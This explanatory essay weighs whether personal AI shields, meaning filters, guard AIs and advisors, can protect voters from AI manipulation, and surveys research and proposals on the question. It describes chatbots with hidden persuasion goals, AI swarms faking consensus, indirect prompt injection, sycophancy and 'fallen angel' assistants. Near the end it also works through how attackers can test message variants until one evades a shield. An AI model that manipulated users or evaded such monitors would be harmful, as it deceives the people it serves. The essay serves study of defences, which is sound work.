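# Can Personal AI Shield Citizens from Manipulation?

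## What the claim says and what it requires

A personal AI shield is an AI system, or one function of a larger assistant, that blocks, flags or explains attempts to manipulate the person who uses it. The idea is a response to worries about other AI systems. The language models behind chatbots can write political messages at almost no cost, tailor each message to a single reader, and keep up a conversation for as long as the reader is willing. Many researchers and policy writers who are hopeful about democracy under these conditions assume that citizens will have their own AI to counter this.

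In its strongest form, the claim is that every citizen can have a personal AI that works only for them, checks what reaches them, and takes the force out of manipulation while leaving honest argument untouched. Voters would then go on forming their own opinions even when anyone can buy machine persuasion. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this claim. It suggests that AI agents could serve as an "epistemic backstop", a last defence for what a person believes, and could flag fallacies and factual errors in political speech as it happens. It adds an important condition, which is that such agents must first have a robust grounding in factual accuracy and critical reasoning.

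### One voter's election week

Suppose a voter, Ana, lives in a city that elects a mayor on Sunday. Her shield runs alongside the chat apps on her phone and reads her messages and feeds. It inspects each item's wording, factual claims, sender and, where possible, the pattern of accounts that passed it on. Then it lets the item through, blocks it, flags it with a warning, or explains what is going on in it.

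Suppose a text message gives Ana the wrong address for her polling station. Hardly anyone would object if her personal AI checked the address against the election office's list and blocked the message.

Tuesday's case is harder. After the candidates' televised debate, the companion chatbot that Ana talks to most evenings asks what she thought of it, and over the next fifteen minutes its replies keep returning to whether one of the candidates is up to the job. Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine nearly this case in *Artificial Influence* and point out that such a chatbot, unlike an attack advertisement, could tailor the doubts it raises to one listener. Blocking the chatbot would cut off a conversation that Ana enjoys, so the shield sends her a private note that it has steered back to the same candidate four times.

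By Wednesday, forty accounts in Ana's neighbourhood group have announced that they are switching their vote to the same person. They may be neighbours, or they may be a swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for many AI-run accounts, each with its own lasting identity, that coordinate to fake a consensus. The paper proposes that platforms offer optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, let users hide them or move them down the feed, and briefly explain where they came from. Ana's shield labels the posts but leaves them where they are.

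On Thursday Ana gets an openly signed leaflet from one of the campaigns, and every statement in it is true. It is the hardest case for the shield that week. On Friday Ana herself asks the AI what each candidate's housing plan would do to her rent.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The shield has to stop manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. Persuasion is broader and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by good reasons. A shield that stopped all persuasion would block ordinary political activity such as debates and canvassing, which candidates use to persuade.

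The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation comes from philosophy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines both for the output of AI systems. Both are output likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is only one kind of manipulation under these definitions. Someone can also manipulate a voter by playing on her guilt or fear, without giving her a false belief.

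These definitions leave out the sender's intent, which suits a personal AI because it cannot observe that intent. Burtell and Woodside also leave intent out, because an AI system may change a user's beliefs even if nobody designed it to. But the definitions do depend on the listener, so the same words might be honest with one voter and manipulative with another. El-Sayed and colleagues add that even a sound argument veers into manipulation if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow.

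In the leaflet, the challenger's campaign writes that burglaries in Ana's district have risen by 12% under the present mayor. The figure is correct, since there were 50 in the year before the mayor took office and 56 last year. A line-by-line fact-check would find no errors, but the campaign leaves out that burglaries fell across the city as a whole and that a change of six in one district may be chance.

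The leaflet uses what El-Sayed and colleagues call cherry-picking, the selective sharing or omission of information. They list it among the ways an AI system can alter the setting in which people choose, and they rank that family of techniques below outright deception in its risk of harm. So there is a case for flagging the leaflet. But voters expect a campaign to select facts that favour its own side, and the mayor's campaign is free to print the citywide figure on its own leaflet. The challenger's leaflet is half of a fair argument if Ana has seen both, but it may mislead her as badly as a lie would if it is the only thing she reads about crime all week.

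To judge the leaflet, a shield needs facts that are not in it, a way to judge which omitted facts matter to a voter, and some information about what Ana already knows. Deciding which omitted facts matter is a political judgement. A blunt rule could avoid that judgement, but flagging everything one-sided would put a warning on nearly all campaign material, and Ana would learn to ignore the warnings. Flagging only falsehoods would miss manipulation that uses true statements. The most sensible response seems to be an explanation that sets the citywide figure beside the local one, though whoever decides what goes into the explanation is also choosing which facts Ana sees. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds of influence is "hard to sustain in practice", and that many ordinary conversations contain both.

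Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to check provenance (who is posting) and coordination (whether supposedly independent accounts move together), and to leave the content of speech alone. This avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to decide what is true. Such a detector might catch Wednesday's forty accounts, but it would not detect manipulation in a signed leaflet.

### Filter, guard and advisor

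The word "shield" covers three designs, and they go wrong in different ways.

A filter removes content or moves it out of sight before the user sees it. Marchal and colleagues use a borrowed phrase, "attention guardians", for filters that would screen out clickbait and irrelevant advertising. Software that re-ranks a social media feed by what its user would be glad to have read is also a filter. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes this idea in some detail. Filters require no effort from the user, but she cannot easily notice their mistakes because she does not see the content they hid.

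An AI guard is a second AI that watches a user's conversation with another AI and warns the user. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one that runs in a web browser and warns the user through an animated dog. It checks each turn of a chat for five patterns, including flattery, favouritism towards a brand, and inserted content the user never asked for. The guard in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), called a warden, reads the whole exchange and after each turn either sends the user a private note or stays silent. It cannot see the other AI's hidden reasoning or block a message. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a "guardian angel" that could do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning, depending on how serious the problem looks. All three guards leave the decision to the user, so they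 cannot protect someone who ignores their warnings.

A personal AI advisor is an assistant that one person consults regularly for information, advice and decisions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, an advanced assistant, which people address in ordinary language and which plans and carries out actions for them in line with their expectations. An advisor could answer Ana's question about her rent. It could also help a layperson deal with a lawyer or a broker, as Marchal and colleagues foresee, by explaining the jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. Good manipulation does not feel like manipulation, and people do not ask about things that seem fine, so an advisor that waits for questions can miss it. An advisor's regular contact with a person who trusts it would also be useful to a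 manipulator. Ana consulted her companion chatbot every day and trusted it, and on Tuesday it disparaged a candidate.

A real product would probably combine the three, but it helps to consider them separately, because evidence that a guard's warnings work is little help in deciding whether people should let a filter choose what they see.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Researchers usually measure how far a message persuades by running a randomised experiment. They randomly assign participants to get either the message or, as a control group, something unrelated or nothing at all. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their politics and gullibility, so if opinions move further in the message group than in the control group, by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The outcome may be an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 or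 a choice the participant makes. When the outcome is a share of people, researchers report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 40% to 30% is ten points.

Testing a shield means exposing every participant to the persuader and giving only some of them the shield. Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people each make four decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire, in conversation with an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, and it succeeded if the participant's final choice matched that goal. Some of those participants would have picked the weaker candidate without any AI, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of how well a shield works. The shield's effect is the difference in success rate between participants who had it and those who didn't.

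In the other two decisions, the assistant was honest. This kept participants from assuming that every assistant was trying to trick them, and it let the researchers count a second kind of error, the false alarm, in which the warden warns about or blocks honest content. If people with a warden make worse choices than people without one when the assistant is honest, false alarms are a likely reason.

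A test that includes only manipulative messages cannot detect whether a shield also reduces trust in honest ones, so a shield could get a perfect score by teaching people to believe nothing. Researchers therefore look for discernment, the ability to tell true or honest content from false or manipulative content. Suppose that people give honest messages an average trust rating of 70 and manipulative ones 50, and that after a warning the ratings fall to 55 and 35. The warning has reduced trust in both kinds of message equally, so discernment, measured by the 20-point gap between them, has not changed.

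### Six conditions

For the claim to hold, a personal AI must recognise manipulation, keep pace with attackers who adapt, change what people do, let honest content through even when it is unwelcome, stay loyal and uncorrupted, and do better than simpler measures. An AI that meets the other conditions but secretly serves someone other than its user is worse than no AI.

The leaflet makes the recognition condition hard to meet. Besides spotting falsehoods, a personal AI has to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, a skill that Marchal and colleagues include in their test of competence for AI agents. It also has to recognise a manipulative pattern in a long conversation even when each sentence is innocent on its own.

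A shield that recognises today's manipulation may still fail against next month's. An adaptive attacker changes its messages in response to the defence, and if it has access to the same shield, it can test drafts until one passes. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical traces of a real grassroots movement. They describe defence as a lasting arms race with the modest goal of making attacks more expensive and easier to discover. The claim about citizens requires more, because a voter who is still fooled gains little from the attack being more expensive.

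A warning must also change what the person does. Ana may read the note about her chatbot, agree with it, and still vote the way the chatbot steered her. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measure noticing manipulation and resisting it separately, by whether participants flag a manipulative turn and whether they comply with the recommendation it served. Compliance is the outcome that matters for an election. A shield does nothing for people who switch it off, and Forethought suspects that users would tolerate an always-on guard only if it were highly reliable.

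The fourth condition is in tension with the first. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more manipulation also causes more false alarms, which add up quickly when most messages are honest. A shield that learns from a voter's reactions could also come to classify honest but unwelcome news, such as a report that her candidate broke the law, as manipulation. Marchal and colleagues worry about an agent that withholds information as too distressing or too complex for its user and so cuts her off from other views. The extreme case is epistemic closure, in which a person's sources and filters keep out the evidence that would correct their beliefs. Manipulators could contribute to this in the scheme of Schroeder and colleagues, where users' feedback feeds a shared warning system, by using a swarm to file false reports against legitimate opponents.

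The company that runs the shield may not be loyal to the user, because it may have a product to sell or a government to please. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for close variants of its helpful tools that manipulate or constrain their users' choices. Outsiders can also turn the AI against its user. Marchal and colleagues mention indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the AI follows them when it reads the text. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can be mistaken for loyalty, but it leaves the user with nobody to tell her when she is wrong.

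Finally, there are alternatives to the shield that don't need a personal AI. These include media literacy lessons, content labels, plain warnings, and prebunking (also called inoculation), which means teaching people to recognize a manipulation technique before they encounter it. They tend to be cheap, and none requires reading anyone's private messages. A trial that compares a shield with no protection can show that the shield has some effect. To justify giving every citizen an AI that reads their mail, the shield would have to beat a short lesson or a one-line warning by enough to outweigh its false alarms and the trust it requires.

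## Where imagined futures and policy proposals rely on a personal AI shield

Protective AIs appear in fiction about good futures and in proposals for new products and policies. These sources show what their authors expect a shield to do and which of the six conditions they take for granted, but cannot show that a shield works, since most of the systems exist only on paper. Most of the designs protect shoppers, social media users or people about to send an angry email, and few protect voters from campaigns.

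### Filters that do the shopping

"Computing Counsel" won one of the third places in a contest for imagined worlds set in 2045, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding Competition* page, entries had to be plausible and consistent but did not have to be forecasts, and entrants could be as hopeful as they liked. The institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about eight of the entries, carries a notice that the ideas are not the institute's own positions.

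In this world, advertisers and the makers of ad filters fight an arms race that ends the internet as people know it. Mark L., a machine learning expert and one of the entry's three authors, explained how the filters win in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series. In his example, a filter buying trousers for its owner collects anonymous reports from other people's AI systems about what their owners bought and how satisfied they were. It starts with an estimate of how likely its owner is to be happy with the trousers and revises it with each report, a process called Bayesian updating. The advertisement counts for little compared with these reports, and the owner never sees it.

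To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the filter starts at even odds that a pair of trousers is good, and that good trousers earn a favourable report 80% of the time and bad ones 40%. Each independent favourable report then doubles the odds, so three of them bring the odds to eight to one that the trousers are good. But if the filter can't tell real reports from fake ones, a seller can get the same odds for bad trousers by planting three fakes.

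The method also works better for buying trousers than for choosing a mayor. A buyer knows within weeks whether the trousers were any good, and thousands of other people have bought the same pair. The challenger has never been mayor, so Ana cannot collect reports of what that is like. Plenty of people have lived under the present mayor, but they disagree about how it went. Some of their opinions come from earlier campaigns, so a filter that pooled them would include propaganda.

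Alex Pentland, a data scientist with posts at Stanford and MIT, proposes something similar for the real world. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) reports his argument that a personal shopping agent will look at specifications, price and other buyers' experiences, not the smiling people in an advertisement. His agent and the filters of "Computing Counsel" both avoid the problem of people ignoring warnings, because the AI does the choosing. That only works for choices people can hand over. Ana can let an agent pick her trousers, but she has to cast her own vote on Sunday, after seeing plenty of the candidates' advertising.

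Being unaffected by smiling faces probably doesn't make an agent hard to manipulate, because it is vulnerable to other things, such as fake reviews and instructions hidden in a product page.

### Keeping the advisor loyal

In "Computing Counsel", websites that depend on advertising disappear when it stops working. Someone who wants to learn about a subject tells an AI, which gathers the information and writes a page for that one reader. A system that began by screening out advertisements now writes much of what its owner reads. The podcast's host asked how a reader could find a mistake in a page that nobody else has. Mark L. replied that the original timeline had not specifically addressed this and that the problem wasn't easy. He suggested building the system from parts with competing incentives to be accurate, perhaps a sceptic and an enthusiast.

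The entry does propose a way to keep advisors honest. Each advisor is a "parliament" of subsystems that compete for control of it, and each person has several advisors, which would notice and punish one that began grabbing resources. When the host asked what would stop one subsystem from winning for good, Mark L. suggested that a subsystem might tire after exerting itself, as a region of the brain does, and that the chips would be hard to copy. He then called this a hand wave, and he had no good answer to the possibility that one part gets slightly smarter than the others and takes over their goals. Advisors that watch each other may also all have the same fault. For example, three advisors from one company, trained on the same data, could all be wrong about the same candidate.

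The Secure Talk Podcast summarises Pentland's idea of "loyal agents", AI systems with a legal duty to serve their user's interests, like the duty doctors and lawyers have. He thinks early regulation matters less than audit trails, which record what an agent did, and liability, which gives users someone to sue if the agent harms them. Legal Tech Monitor adds that he considers existing law sufficient and is working with Consumer Reports, a consumer-rights non-profit, to build transparency, consent and accountability into these agents.

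This could work well where the harm is visible in the record, for example when an agent picks the more expensive of two identical kettles because the seller pays its provider a commission. Political advice is harder to police. Suppose Ana's advisor mentions the challenger's failures slightly more often than the mayor's. The trail would contain every word, but Ana would have to suspect something before she looked, and a court would then have to decide what a fair account of the two candidates was. A duty of loyalty also doesn't guarantee competence, since a loyal doctor can still miss an illness.

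A related proposal, *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), would give ordinary people trusted personal AI agents that question and contest important decisions made by institutions' AI systems. An agent might contest a refused loan, for example. Such an agent acts after an institution has made a decision about its user, but a shield against manipulation has to act while the user is still making up her own mind.

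Mark L. also raised a danger that exists even when every AI is loyal to its owner. In the example, a man eats garlic at lunch. Each of his friends' AI systems detects this, estimates a 1% chance of an unpleasant meeting, and steers its owner towards somebody else. Because the systems all reason the same way, none of his friends wants to see him that afternoon, and he has no idea why. Similarly, if every shield in a city demoted a small newspaper over the same small risk of error, the paper could lose its readers even though nobody had decided to silence it.

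### A world where the AI serves the seller

"Hall of Mirrors", another third-place entry, has similar AI systems but no such protection. Michael Vassar described his scenario in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on narrow AI. Today's language models have developed into cheap, capable tools that still cannot do important original mathematics, and the world's one fully general AI is kept in quarantine. People live in separate media bubbles, determined almost entirely by which commercial or open-source products reach them first, starting in childhood, though capable parents can choose a bubble for their children. Vassar supposed that hundreds of millions of people would be "effectively mind-controlled by AI".

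These people have good AI tutors and decent AI therapists, and their suicide rate is well below today's. But the systems lead them towards goals the designers chose, mostly consuming products. Vassar remarked that even an exploitative bubble gains from keeping its inhabitants mentally healthy enough to go on collecting government benefits. Presumably the AI of "Computing Counsel" could run these bubbles and the AI of "Hall of Mirrors" could filter advertisements. Much of the difference between the two worlds is whether the AI is loyal to its user, which is the fifth condition.

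Vassar offered his world as something close to a best case, and thought it more than 70% likely that such a system would collapse before it reached that point. As a remedy, he suggested that developers could use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour they want, to train language models to question claims, call out falsehoods and notice the emotional pressures in a social situation. He reasoned that people find it hard to object to nonsense when everyone around them goes along with it, and that an AI could object alongside them. That would help people who already have doubts, but people content in a bubble have little reason to look for an AI that argues with them.

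### Labels for swarms

The swarm paper deals with political manipulation directly, and its proposal changed between versions. In the 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues describe AI shields as small modules in the browser or operating system. The shield uses the same signals as the platform's own swarm detectors to score posts on the user's device, so that what she reads stays private. The shields then send anonymous feedback to a public dashboard, and this feedback improves the central detectors. The preprint presents the feedback as purely beneficial.

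The version published in *Science* in January 2026 keeps the preprint's optional shields and local scoring but drops the detail about browsers and operating systems. It adds the warning about swarms that file false reports.

Schroeder and colleagues also give good reasons to distrust a shield that a platform designs and supplies, even one that runs on the user's own phone. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often cannot tell a sophisticated bot from a person, so they can't punish a platform by leaving it. Voluntary measures may therefore fail, and the paper recommends financial pressure, such as removing platforms that don't comply from app stores.

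Exposure also has a downside. According to both versions, some attackers may be happy to be caught, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting any of it. Real users will also be mistaken for bots, and their opponents can exploit the accusation. An accurate shield that labels a third of Ana's feed could leave her better informed about those posts but more suspicious of her actual neighbours. The paper gives no evidence on how readers respond to the labels, so it leaves open which effect would be larger.

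### Warnings about oneself and about others

Forethought's guardian angel would mainly protect users from their own mistakes. The sketch lists detectors for ethical, reputational, legal, privacy, financial and interpersonal mistakes, and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry, but it lists none for manipulation by others. One of the suggested first projects is an email plug-in that detects a heated tone and proposes a cooling-off period.

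Such a system might stop some manipulation by accident. A telephone scammer who rushes a pensioner into a bank transfer would trigger both the financial detector and the haste detector. A chatbot that lowers Ana's opinion of a candidate over many evenings of conversation would probably trigger neither, because she does nothing risky until she votes, alone in a booth.

Other tools in the series are closer to what a voter needs. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes rhetoric highlighting, which would automatically flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite. Reliability tracking would show how well a speaker's past statements on a topic have held up and attach a warning to speakers with a bad record. Neither tool would settle the case of the burglary leaflet, because somebody would still have to decide whether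 leaving out the citywide trend is misleading.

A third tool, "community notes for everything", leaves more of that decision to readers. It would attach context to a misleading item when a large proportion of readers find it helpful. Ana could see the citywide burglary figure this way without any single company choosing it, although an organised group of readers, or a swarm, might try to control which context she sees.

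The same overview proposes tests that compare AI systems by how reliably they avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation. These would be useful because Ana cannot judge her advisor's honesty from its manner. She could choose an advisor with good results, much as people choose a car with a good crash rating, but this would only help if the advisor behaves in her home as it did in the test.

Forethought calls its sketch of guardian angels a rough research note. It expects platforms to resist add-ons that draw attention away from their advertising, and it worries that guardian angels could seem paternalistic. It also suspects that some of the people who would gain most from an AI coach for reflection would be among the least likely to use one. That would be a serious problem for a shield meant for every citizen.

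### The texts against the six conditions

The table covers the three shields whose authors explain them most fully, and includes both versions of the swarm paper. "Argues" means that the authors give a mechanism or reason for expecting a condition to hold, and "assumes" means that their design needs the condition but they give no reason to expect it. "Names the risk" means that the authors themselves point out how their design could fail.

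| Condition | "Computing Counsel", Future of Life Institute | Schroeder and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Schroeder and colleagues, *Science* 2026 | Forethought, guardian angels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise manipulation | Argues: the filter checks the product, so it can disregard the advertisement | Argues: detectors find coordinated accounts | Argues the same; names the risk of confusing swarms with real grassroots movements | Ignores: the detectors look for the user's own mistakes |
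| Keep pace with attackers | Argues that pooled reports defeat advertising; ignores fake reports | Argues: simulated attacks before elections harden the detectors | Names the risk: expects a lasting arms race | Ignores |
| Change what people do | Argues: the AI makes the purchase | Assumes that labels work | Assumes that labels work | Argues for nudges of graded strength; names the risk of low uptake |
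| Let honest content through | Assumes; names the risk of unfair exclusion | Names the risk: real users taken for bots | Names the same risk and adds false reports | Names the risk of unreliable, annoying warnings |
| Stay loyal and uncorrupted | Argues for advisors that check each other; names the risk of a takeover | Assumes honest feedback | Names the risk: corrupted feedback and platforms' incentives | Names the risk of "fallen angels" |
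| Beat simpler measures | Ignores | Ignores: recommends prebunking alongside shields | Ignores: recommends prebunking alongside shields | Compares only with ordinary chatbots |

The last row is the emptiest. Schroeder and colleagues want prebunking campaigns as well as shields, but they do not ask how much a shield would add for someone who has already received prebunking. Forethought concedes that its dedicated tools may turn out no better than a standard chatbot. That comparison is fair for a product designer, but it doesn't cover a one-line warning. Comparing shields with lessons or warnings matters more in a proposal that platforms should build shields for millions of people than in a short story.

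The authors disagree most clearly about whether defenses can keep pace with manipulation. In "Computing Counsel", the filters win outright and advertising dies, whereas Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race that neither side wins.

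## Arguments about whether defence can keep pace with persuasion

The outcome of this arms race depends on whether better AI helps persuaders or shields more. Much of the writing on this question comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that AI systems will manipulate people to gain power. They wrote most of it before chatbots became common, so they argue more from principle than from data.

### Matching the attacker

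The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the most general reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that whatever an AI system that doesn't share people's goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, because an extra move never hurts.

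Christiano takes the underlying argument from Jessica Taylor. If hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and the same skill at gaining influence as the AI. Each group is then in the same position as the AI and can expect an equal share, so people as a whole keep their 99%. The argument only works if people have their own AI that is about as capable as the hostile AI and does what they want.

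Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, commented that this was less an assumption than a goal. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal of making it true. So he was not predicting that defenders will keep pace.

If the challenger in an election buys a persuasive AI, the mayor can buy one too, and the result may stay close to what it would have been if neither had. But this doesn't protect voters like Ana. If the two AIs are equally good manipulators, their effects on the vote count may cancel out even though most of the voters they reached have been manipulated. Ana needs a shield that can match a persuader. The claim that a shield can do this is stronger than the claim that two persuaders can match each other, because recognising a manipulative message is a different task from writing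 one.

A shield does have one advantage over a rival campaign: its knowledge of its user. It can see what Ana has already read, how her opinions have changed, and whether several senders are pushing the same claim at her through different apps. Each sender normally sees only its own messages. Banks already use anomaly-detection models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025). But a bank soon learns whether the model was right, because customers complain about payments they didn't make. Ana is unlikely to report being manipulated into changing her mind, so her shield would get much less feedback.

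The advantage also shrinks if the attacker knows Ana equally well, as her companion chatbot might after months of evening conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, makes the general point that chat logs and similar data can strengthen a community's own persuasion but can also help outsiders who obtain them. The shield's own file on Ana would therefore be useful to an attacker who stole it.

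### Whether debate favours the side that is right

Defenders might not need to match every trick if honest argument has its own advantage. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argues that it does. He calls reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Under ideal conditions, they can present better evidence and cite more experts. He calls rhetoric a symmetric weapon because it works for anyone who is good at it. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander therefore expects people who rely on rhetoric to win only by luck, about half the time.

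If Alexander is right, a shield could do a lot of good by making evidence count for more in political argument. His argument is also a reason to prefer explanations to counter-persuasion. A shield that answered the chatbot's appeal to Ana's fears with an appeal to her hopes would be using a symmetric weapon, which would work just as well if the shield were wrong.

But his conditions for a real debate are demanding. Two people with opposing views must have chosen to talk, each accepting that the other might change their mind. They must stick to an agreed subject, with no audience keeping score. He concedes that the ideal conditions may never occur, and that such debate is slow, doesn't scale, and works only on people willing to take part in good faith. Ana's talk with her chatbot on Tuesday looked a little like this, since it was private and friendly. But if somebody built the chatbot to disparage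 one candidate, the conversation could change only Ana's mind.

Kokotajlo considers what would happen if every side of a debate had powerful software for making arguments. He thinks the correct side could then win more often, but he doesn't think this is probable, because he sees no sign of it after about two decades of widespread internet use. He allows that it might happen in some domains with the right rules of debate. Researchers have since formally studied such rules for AI systems arguing before a judge.

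Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives another reason for doubt in a 2026 opinion piece on the university's website. He writes that conversations with language models can lead people away from conspiracy theories, but that the same models can lead people into them just as easily. If so, persuasion by a single AI is symmetric. Alexander's argument could still hold where people hear both sides, because people have to compare the evidence to see which side's is better.

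### Where the symmetry may break

Christiano treats persuasion as a possible exception to his assumption. People can copy a hostile AI's way of making money, but a persuader can change what people want, and they may be unable to do the same to an AI with fixed goals. In a reply to Dai, Christiano described a related failure, in which people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". He thought this case probably belonged in his essay.

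In the same exchange, Dai objected that people cannot copy a strategy they are unable to understand. He added that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will also defer to her mistakes, which attackers can exploit. For example, if the chatbot convinces Ana that her shield is being silly, and she tells the shield to stop sending notes about the chatbot, a deferential shield would obey. A shield that overruled her would be harder to get around this way, but she would have less control over it.

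Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, also worries about AI that is trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to confuse them. He expects human values to have similar weaknesses, so even a helpful AI might lead a person into situations where her judgement fails. One defence against deliberate manipulation would be to cut off all outside contact, including with other people, who may be repeating what an AI told them. Dai rejects this because it would stunt a person's moral development. It would also leave Ana with little basis for choosing a mayor.

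Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that it is easier to train an AI to persuade people than to explain things correctly. Developers can train a persuader by asking people after each conversation whether it convinced them, and Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people earning $20 an hour. To train an explainer, developers need experts to check the explanations. Training a shield is difficult for the same reason, because somebody has to label examples as manipulative or honest, and much of a campaign leaflet could be hard to label. The persuader's feedback is also limited. It is easy to ask people what they believe straight after a chat, but harder to find out whether the change lasted or affected what they did.

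Barnes argues that people have some natural resistance to manipulation because evolution probably favoured those who were hard to manipulate, so a short conversation with an untrusted stranger shouldn't easily change anything important. This is less reassuring about an AI companion, which doesn't have the limited time for each person that persuaders have always had. Barnes compares its possible influence to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse. Burtell and Woodside add that an AI does not tire and has no reputation to protect, although its lack of a body and many people's distrust of new technology may make it less persuasive.

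When people adopt a defence could matter as much as how well it works. Barnes thinks good filters would protect people who adopt them before persuasion becomes powerful. After that there is probably a "point of no return", because whoever controls the persuasive systems could also take over efforts to certify which AI is truthful. The danger for Ana is that a persuader influences which AI she chooses to protect her.

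Defenders could look for manipulation techniques before attackers find them. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Tom Davidson (2023) proposes that AI systems search for human vulnerabilities so that people can learn, with AI assistance, to resist the techniques that exploit them. A respondent to Davidson's post points out that the same knowledge would help attackers until everyone had the training or the software, and questions whether learning to resist a technique is easier than learning to use it.

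Attackers also have more freedom. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological threats, treats the legal limits on defensive AI as a fundamental asymmetry. For instance, a legitimate shield has to comply with privacy law, which a foreign propaganda team may ignore.

None of this shows that defence must lose. Kokotajlo lists many reasons to expect stronger persuasion. One is that persuasive AI could learn constantly from a whole population, while past propagandists had to rely on slow, noisy signals. But he expects defences to improve too, and overall he predicts a gradual and fairly modest decline in how well societies form their beliefs.

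### Most warnings could be wrong

A shield could be as capable as the attacker's AI and still give mostly false alarms, because most messages are honest. Suppose Ana receives 1,000 messages in a month and 20 of them are manipulative. Her shield catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 18 manipulative messages but also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. Ana sees 67 warnings, and only 18 of them, about 27%, are right.

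The same result follows from the odds. Before the shield checks a message, the odds that it is manipulative are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The shield flags 90% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones, so a warning multiplies the odds by 18, making them 18 to 49. For a warning to be right half the time, the shield would have to flag manipulative messages at 49 times the rate of honest ones.

Catching more manipulation would barely increase the share of warnings that are correct. If the shield caught all 20 manipulative messages with the same false alarm rate, 29% of its warnings would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, raising the share to about 65%. The share also depends on how common manipulation is. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were manipulative, perhaps in the last days of a dirty campaign, about 82% of the original shield's warnings would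 be correct.

These numbers matter most for a shield that blocks messages, since Ana would lose 49 honest messages to get rid of 18 manipulative ones. Adding a line of context to an honest message instead would do little harm if the context is accurate. An honest but one-sided leaflet looks more like manipulation than a dentist's reminder does, so a large share of the 49 would probably be political messages, which are the ones Ana needs to judge for herself.

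### Testing messages until one gets through

The 90% catch rate also depends on attackers not reacting to the shield. Burtell and Woodside note that an AI can write many candidate messages and choose the most persuasive. An attacker with access to the shield can discard every candidate that the shield flags before choosing.

Suppose each variant of a message has a 10% chance of getting past the shield, and the attacker can test 20 variants in private. The chance that the shield stops all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one gets through about 88% of the time. If a better shield let through only 1% of variants, the attacker's chance with 20 tests would drop to 18%. But about 210 tests would bring it back to 88%, and writing 210 variants is easy for an AI.

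The calculation assumes that the variants are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Twenty rewordings of the same false polling address are not independent if the shield checks the address and ignores the wording. In the extreme case they all pass or all fail together, and the attacker's chance stays at 10%. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than the calculation suggests. Conversation offers further chances to learn, since language models can adapt to a person's replies in real time, as Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan (2026) explain in *Can AI persuade us?*

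A message that gets past a shield also has to persuade people, and removing everything the shield flags may make it dull. If 10% of variants pass and only a quarter of those still persuade, each variant has a 2.5% chance of doing both, and testing 20 variants produces at least one usable message about 40% of the time.

In the best case for an attacker, as Kokotajlo describes it, somebody who steals a copy of an AI can use large amounts of computing power to search for the exact inputs that make it do what they want. Nobody can copy Ana and try ten thousand messages on her, so in this respect her AI is easier to attack than she is.

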